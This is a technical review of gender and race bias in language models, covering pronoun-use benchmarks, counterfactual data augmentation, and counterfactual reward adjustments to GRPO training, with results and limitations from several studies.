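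The nearest evidence concerns more general training. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) had Llama and Pythia models continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", then used a classifier to label how the texts portrayed the person. In the pretrained Llama 13B, the share of negative texts was 3.9 percentage points higher for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for people described with binary terms. The gap was 12.3 points after fine-tuning on instructions, and 13.1 points after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which was meant to make the model helpful and harmless.

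The order of training mattered. Preference training applied directly to the pretrained model narrowed the gap in Pythia 6.9B from 11.3 points to 8.0, but widened it in Llama 13B to 9.5. None of this training used gender swaps, so the study does not test Hafner and colleagues' claim, but it shows that training for harmlessness can worsen the treatment of a group that the usual tests leave out. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the bias benchmarks used for 15 leading model families and found that these concentrated on women and men.

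### Using the pronouns a person has stated

A more practical test is whether a model uses the right pronoun after someone has stated it. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) states a person's pronouns, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and then gives a sentence with a missing pronoun. The model chose among 11 sets of pronouns. Average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns, which is no better than guessing (about 9%). The models tested dated from that time and included GPT-2 and the first LLaMA.

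*I'm fully who I am* (2023) introduced TANGO, a dataset of prompts for models to continue freely, and found that models most often misgendered people who use singular "they" or neopronouns.

Newer models do much better. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the fill-in test on five models. The table gives accuracy without and with worked examples in the prompt.

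| Model | he (%) | they (%) | xe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 → 93.3 | 98.2 → 99.4 | 96.1 → 98.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 → 86.4 | 99.1 → 96.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 → 80.3 | 94.2 → 98.4 | 71.5 → 97.7 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 → 76.3 | 64.4 → 79.4 | 55.7 → 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 → 77.9 | 24.0 → 99.7 | 46.5 → 92.6 |

Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 failed even on "he", so it probably misunderstood the task. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had almost solved the task by mid-2025, and both models are now dated.

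Names still caused errors in some models. In a second test, Tang and colleagues asked models to infer a person's likely gender from the pronouns in a sentence. When the sentence used "he" for someone with a woman's name, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7% of the time, compared with 98.5% for someone with a man's name. This error could affect a transgender man who has kept a woman's name. The test itself is flawed because it counts "non-binary" as the only correct answer for anyone who uses a neopronoun.

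The most recent models also interpret "they" accurately. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested whether people and over 40 model configurations could tell if "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or about one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of human annotators. It was less accurate when "they" referred to a specific person than when it was plural. Interpreting a pronoun is also easier than using it consistently throughout a text.

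### Why stated pronouns get lost

Models are worse at using the right pronoun for someone when the text also mentions another person. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in which a technician is "they" and a customer is "she", and the model must then refer to the technician again. It cites earlier work in which adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no errors.

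To find out why, they copied parts of a model's internal state from one story into another and checked whether the pronoun changed. They found three influences: the pronoun stated for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the job. Combinations of the three accounted for at least 91% of predictions in the ten open models they studied. The parts of the state that carried the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlapped. Removing a job stereotype from a model could therefore also weaken its ability to keep track of the pronouns a person has asked for. The study did not test this, and it did not cover neopronouns.

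Fill-in tests miss other failures. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared these tests with freely generated text and found that the two methods gave different results on misgendering in 20.2% of cases. They then read 2,400 generated texts and found that models often avoided pronouns, with Llama-70B doing so especially for people who use "xe". Some models called Elizabeth a girl after being told that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his. A program that checks only pronouns would miss both problems. Nearly all the models tested in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she".

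### Swaps with three or more versions

A two-column list can be extended with a column for each set of pronouns. Researchers already do this to some extent when measuring bias. DiscrimEval, for example, has a non-binary version of each decision. For training, a program could write every sentence four times, with "he", "she", "they" and "xe", which would quadruple the data, or pick one version at random to keep the size the same.

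Changing "she" to "they" also changes the verb, so "she works" becomes "they work". The reverse swap is harder, because a program must first decide whether "they" means one person or several. Starting from text already known to be about one person avoids this problem. Eight neopronoun users told Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) that search and replace would work for turning "they" into neopronouns in the *ProText* dataset.

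Tang and colleagues recommend training on text that includes more non-binary people, but they did not try it. Dev and colleagues object to treating all non-binary people as a single third category, which their respondents considered harmful. Adding more columns to the word list would reduce this problem but not remove it, because some people use several sets of pronouns and new ones keep appearing. The extra copies of a text also repeat the same story with a different pronoun, so they add no information about non-binary people's lives.

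### Neutral wording

Another option is to remove gender instead of reversing it, such as by replacing "he" and "she" with "they". Neutral sentences did better than reversed ones in Chen and colleagues' stereotype tests, but a lower stereotype score does not show that a model will call someone "xe" or "she" when asked.

Neutral wording can erase a person's identity, for example when a model uses "they" for a transgender woman who has said her pronouns are "she" and "her". Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that this can be misgendering, which they describe as a known slight against transgender and non-binary people. Their scoring still accepts neutral pronouns because none of their texts states a preference, so a model that called everyone "they" would get a perfect score.

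In one study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote 640 short texts in a journalistic or humorous style. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of cases. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. The models also changed "Mr. Jackson", whom the original called "they", to "the Jacksons".

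The models sometimes replaced a stated "he" with "they", as in examples about a florist, a hairdresser and a designer. Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the pronoun went against the stereotype for the job or the job had no stereotype. Such neutral wording preserves the stereotype, because it removes the gender of a male florist but not of a female one. A developer who wants neutral wording would have to limit it to people whose gender the text doesn't state.

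### Stating pronouns and giving examples

The third repair needs no training. The user states the pronouns in the prompt and adds a few example sentences that use other people's pronouns correctly. In Hossain and colleagues' test, this raised accuracy on neopronouns to 64.7% at best, and adding more examples eventually stopped helping. In Tang and colleagues' test, it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on "xe" from 71.5% to 97.7%.

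Accuracy on "he", however, dropped in four of the five models, by 3 to 12.5 points. The choice of examples may be one reason. Hossain and colleagues drew theirs at random from 11 sets of pronouns, eight of which were neopronouns, and a prompt like that could lower the probability a model gives to "he". If Tang and colleagues did the same, examples with pronouns in more ordinary proportions might cause a smaller drop.

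Hossain and colleagues found that the best way to state a person's pronouns depended on the pronouns. For neopronouns, models were more accurate with a full sentence ("Aamari's pronouns are ...") than with the pronouns in brackets after the name (9.5% against 5.9%). For "they", the brackets worked better (40.9% against 27.4%). These figures come from old models, and the difference may have disappeared since.

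Stating pronouns also requires people to disclose them. Dev and colleagues note that some non-binary people use "they" elsewhere but accept "she" at work because they have not told their coworkers that they are non-binary. An assistant that remembered a pronoun from a private conversation and used it in a work email could reveal what the person had chosen to keep private.

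## Reinforcement learning on paired prompts

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, another program scores them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. In October 2026, Demir and colleagues showed that this stage can make a model treat women and men less equally even as its responses become more helpful. They then changed the scoring to account for both prompts in a counterfactual pair.

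### Earlier training with preferred and rejected answers

Researchers had already used paired prompts in preference training, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, did this with about 1,500 medical questions. They added a random gender and race to a neutral question and had the model answer it twice. Google's Gemini answered the neutral version, and they treated whichever of the model's answers was closer in meaning to Gemini's as the preferred one. After training, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made decisions about whether to give pain treatment that differed less between groups, with no major loss of accuracy on a separate medical test. However, an answer isn't fair just because it is closer to Gemini's, and Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that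 both answers could be fair or both unfair.

Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, had models rate the quality of school lessons from transcripts. Irrelevant facts about the teacher, such as a prestigious certificate, shifted some ratings by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Their method uses the model's own reasoning without the irrelevant fact as the preferred answer and its reasoning with the fact as the rejected answer.

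A simpler version of this training removed the bias but made the ratings useless. Two of the four models gave every lesson the same rating, and the other two gave ratings unrelated to those of experts. A model can avoid bias by always giving the same answer, so Nam and Demszky also trained on the experts' ratings. On average, this cut the bias by 84% and raised the correlation with the experts by 52%, although the correlation was still no higher than 0.23. The training used facts only about teaching experience, but the rating gap between a teacher described as a white woman and one described as a black man also shrank in three models, while growing in the fourth.

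Both methods need a neutral version of the prompt and a good answer to it. Demir and colleagues instead compare the responses to the two versions with each other.

### How GRPO scores a response

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a number, the reward $r(x, y)$, that estimates how good the response is. Developers train it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. If people chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, training reduces

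$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt matters. A reward model that added 5 to the reward for every response to one prompt would fit people's choices just as well. A reward of 8 under one prompt and 6 under another therefore does not show that the first response is better.

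Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares only responses to the same prompt. The model writes a group of responses, 16 in this study, and each reward $r_i$ becomes

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive $z_i$ more likely and those with a negative $z_i$ less likely.

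Suppose the reward model scores a warm reply 6 and a plain list 4 when the prompt mentions a woman, and the reverse when it mentions a man. GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so the model learns to write warm replies for women and plain lists for men.

Rewarding unbiased text does not by itself add that comparison. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) used GRPO with a reward model trained to measure bias, but that model scores each response separately. Both the warm reply and the plain list could score well, since neither is biased in isolation.

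### The reward model's own bias

Gender cues can change a reward model's preferences even when the response stays the same. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found this effect when a sentence such as "I am a woman." was put before otherwise identical responses. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports substantial and consistent gender differences in the scores of reward models for image generators.

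Demir and colleagues changed the gender in the prompt instead. Their reward model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. They used only responses without gendered words, so that the reward model scored identical text under both prompts. The reward was higher under the male prompt in 73.8% of cases. In the equivalent test for race, it was higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of cases.

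The size of the difference depended on which prompt the model had been answering. Responses to male prompts scored 0.379 higher on average under the male prompt than under the female one. For responses to female prompts, the difference was only 0.088. These figures combine two effects:

- The average of the two, about 0.23, is a general advantage for male prompts. GRPO cancels it, because it raises every reward in the group equally.
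- Half the difference between them, about 0.15, is a bonus for responses that match the gender in the prompt. GRPO does not cancel this bonus, so it teaches the model to tailor its responses to gender.

These responses contain no gendered words, so the reward model must have based the bonus on other differences in content or style.

### Invariant, dependent and agnostic pairs

The training data contains 2,582 counterfactual pairs, of which 946 differ in gender (female or male) and 1,636 in race (black or white). The prompts come from public collections of health questions, general requests and facts about well-known people. Each pair has one of three labels.

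| Label | Pairs | Example | Suitable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a black or a white user | The same advice and tone for both |
| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Different content for each |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either the same or different |

A pair is dependent if one version describes something impossible, if the answers must name different people, if the attribute changes a health risk, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between the groups. For invariant pairs, both answers should give advice of the same depth and assume the same ability.

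The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote the paired prompts. If the original prompt did not mention gender or race, Kimi added a short description, as in "As a man, I am looking to buy a home". GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then checked each pair and chose its label, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tested four additions to GRPO, all for invariant pairs. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts in a pair, and let $y$ and $y'$ be responses to them.

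Response Matching compares the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. At every token of a response, it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them and adds the average to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \text{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; P(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. Like Gupta and colleagues' blending, Response Matching makes no exception for pronouns, so it penalises even harmless differences such as "she" and "he".

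Reward Symmetrization avoids this by comparing rewards instead of words. A program $\tau$ swaps the gendered words in a response, turning "She can call her doctor tomorrow" into "He can call his doctor tomorrow". The response then receives the average of two rewards:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\big]$$

In the example above, the warm reply and the plain list both average 5, so the model no longer gets a higher reward for writing one for women and the other for men. But averaging can still favor a response that suits only one gender. In an example from Demir and colleagues, a response with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats a response with rewards of 5 and 5.

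Reward Expectation Matching penalises a gap directly. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average rewards for the responses to the two prompts, it minimises $\frac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$. In practice, each response to $x$ gets an adjusted score:

$$z_i - \alpha\,(\bar{r}_{-i} - \bar{r}')(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i})$$

Here $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, $\bar{r}'$ is the average for the other prompt, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Leaving out response $i$ keeps its reward from affecting the estimated gap. Suppose the other responses to the male prompt average 8 and those to the female prompt average 6. A response to the male prompt with a reward of 10 loses $0.1 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.4$. By the matching formula for the other prompt, a response to the female prompt with a reward of 8 gains 0.4.

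This method compares rewards from different prompts, which have no common scale. Skywork gives male prompts a general advantage of about 0.23, so identical responses would score higher for men. Training would then make the responses to men slightly worse to close a gap that does not exist. The method can also miss real differences when average rewards are equal. If women get warm replies and men get plain lists, but both earn a reward of 6, the gap is zero and the method changes nothing.

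Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves both problems by comparing the two sets of responses under the same prompt. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\big)^2$$

If $x$ is the female prompt, the first term scores the man's responses as responses to the woman, after swapping their gendered words. Any general advantage for one prompt now cancels out. In the example, under the woman's prompt, her warm replies score 6 and the man's lists score 4, so the gap is 2. The gap disappears if both people get the same mix of replies.

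The swapping program uses a word list much like those for counterfactual data augmentation and has similar weaknesses. It also swaps the gender of everyone in the response, so advice to a son becomes advice to a daughter.

### Ordinary training raised helpfulness and bias together

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned people. This starting model treated the groups much alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, once with ordinary GRPO and once with each of the four additions.

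To evaluate open-ended responses, they used three other language models as judges. The judges scored each response on four points:

- whether its advice would stay the same for the other group
- whether it assumed the same ability
- whether its tone was neutral
- whether it avoided irrelevant comments on gender or race

The researchers averaged the four scores, took the median across the three judges and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. They held out a quarter of the data for testing and repeated the training four times, so that every pair served once as test data.

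Ordinary GRPO raised the model's helpfulness rewards on prompts that did not mention people. It also produced the largest difference between groups on DiscrimEval's yes/no decisions, the lowest accuracy on Difference Awareness questions that require equal treatment, and the lowest scores on all four points in open-ended responses. For example, when asked about the training of a typical female chef, the model wrote that women excel in plant-based cuisine. It recommended "culturally competent" support when asked how to help a black grandmother choose a plan under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, but not when asked about a white grandmother.

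On BBQ, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was more accurate than the starting model on questions with a definite answer and less biased on the ambiguous ones. A developer who tested only with BBQ would have missed the problem and concluded that the training had reduced bias.

All four additions left general helpfulness about the same as with ordinary GRPO, but they did not work equally well. Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests but poorly in open-ended responses. For instance, one prompt asked about the role of a male "change management executive" and another asked about a female one. The response about the man described leadership, training and risk management, while the one about the woman made expertise in gender and inclusion one of her main duties. The judges gave this pair 27 out of 100, although the average divergence between the next-word probabilities was only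 0.007.

Response Matching compares the two prompts after the same preceding text, which helps explain the small divergence. Once a response mentions gender inclusion, the model is likely to continue on that subject under either prompt. Only the few tokens that introduce the subject differ much, and they have little effect on an average over hundreds of tokens. A forced-choice test avoids this problem because it depends on a single token.

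Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the model added paragraphs about gender. It explained two types of mortgage to a man without mentioning his gender, but told a woman that women often prefer fixed rates and that career interruptions make fixed rates safer for women. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts, in which case averaging would not discourage it. The transformed method compares the woman's response with the one the man received, so it can detect a reward that comes from extra commentary.

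Transformed Reward Expectation Matching scored highest on open-ended responses, with 95 on the Medicare pair and 92 on the chef pair, compared with 47 and 61 for ordinary GRPO. Most of its remaining faults were disclaimers and unnecessary comments, such as a note that the path to becoming a chef is the same for men and women. Its lead may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ partly by comparing judge scores. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but made the responses less helpful and lowered the judge score.

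The additions slowed the growth of bias during training, but no method restored the starting model's invariance. Even with the transformed method, the responses to a prompt ended up scoring 0.41 to 0.97 higher on average than the swapped responses from the other prompt, compared with almost no difference for the starting model.

Some of the increase on DiscrimEval may not reflect bias. The test measures differences in log-odds, which can widen just because a model becomes more certain of all its answers. Using matched paraphrases as a control, as Yang and colleagues did, would show how much more sensitive the model had become to any change in wording. The open-ended examples are better evidence of bias, since rewording alone is unlikely to explain advice about plant-based cuisine.

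### Why OpenAI found the opposite

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* found that reinforcement learning reduced gender bias. The study tested whether ChatGPT answers real requests differently depending on the user's name, which the service can store from earlier conversations. The researchers generated responses to the same request for users with typically female and male names. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

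Such pairs also arise by chance. If someone asks for "ECE" projects, the model may suggest projects in either early childhood education or electrical engineering. Suppose it picks each field half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another 25% the reverse will happen. The study therefore subtracts the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which here gives zero.

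On a random sample of chats, the measured bias was below 0.1% for every model tested. It was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. Four models were also tested before reinforcement learning, when their bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large as in the final versions.

The models' different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's fine-tuning data included text with people, so its models still had bias for reinforcement learning to remove. Demir and colleagues had removed people from their fine-tuning data, which left little bias to reduce. OpenAI may also have used other methods to reduce bias in its final models after fine-tuning.

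The prompts differed too. OpenAI kept the user's name in the background and, in some tests, told the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. Demir and colleagues put gender or race in the request itself, as in "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" Mentioning gender or race this way may suggest that the user wants the model to consider it. Together, the two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can increase or reduce bias, depending on the reward model, the starting model and the prompts.

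### Training with prompts where gender matters

A model trained only on invariant pairs might learn to ignore gender even when it is relevant. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that added dependent pairs and prompts without people. They applied Reward Symmetrization or the transformed method only to the invariant pairs and used ordinary rewards for the rest, because there is no single correct way for dependent responses to differ.

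The judges rated the dependent responses on judgement, tone and use of relevant information. The overall score fell during training with ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting model's with either addition. All three versions used relevant information to a similar degree, and more than the starting model did. On agnostic pairs, both additions scored higher than ordinary GRPO, whether the judges used the criteria for invariant or for dependent responses.

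Results on the forced-choice tests were less favourable. On Difference Awareness questions that require a distinction between groups, accuracy rose with ordinary GRPO and Reward Symmetrization but stayed lower with the transformed method. On questions that require equal treatment, accuracy held steady with the transformed method and fell with the other two. A model that had only become less likely to distinguish between groups would show the same pattern. The DiscrimEval gap grew with all three versions and ended at the same level, so the additions gave no lasting benefit on that test.

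Demir and colleagues suggest that the model learned to distinguish invariant requests from dependent ones. The judges' ratings support this, but the Difference Awareness results suggest that the change was at least partly a general shift towards equal treatment.

### Who decides when gender matters

The labels determine which differences the training removes, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute the labels. Under their labeling policy, positively framed requests are invariant by default. A dependent label requires naming the specific content that should differ, and unclear cases are labeled agnostic.

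The boundary is sometimes hard to defend. Gift recommendations count as agnostic, for example, but a question about which Disneyland rides a ten-year-old boy or girl would enjoy counts as invariant. Parents might disagree about whether either answer should depend on the child's gender. Since GPT-5.6 Sol applied the policy, the labels may also reflect that model's biases. The researchers plan to release the paired prompts but not the evaluation criteria, to avoid presenting their judgements as the correct ones. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the criteria makes the results harder to check.

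Language models score the open-ended responses. For each score, the model is given only one response and has to estimate how that response would read for the other group. It could miss a difference that is clear only when the two responses are compared, such as slightly gentler rides for girls.

The judges' input also includes the group that the prompt mentions. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype when its input showed which group had received each response. It sometimes did so even after the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem, and GPT-4o's ratings for gender then had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human ratings on 50 pairs of responses. Demir and colleagues compared their judges with one another but not with people.

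On invariant pairs, all three judges gave the same score in 81% of cases. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because most scores were near the maximum. These figures come from the starting model's responses, so they do not measure how well the judges agree on the more biased responses that appeared later in training.

Still, a strength of the study is that the judges did not supply the rewards. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) had a language model rewrite climate change messages aimed at different groups. Narrowing the gap on a word-based measure of persuasive language widened the differences in style that independent model judges reported.

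The results come from one reward model and one language model with 4 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading chatbots. The pairs cover only women and men, and black and white people, so the training doesn't specifically address non-binary people. Demir and colleagues have not yet tested models that reason before they answer. They plan to develop reward models that ignore irrelevant mentions of gender and race, which would address the problem closer to its source.
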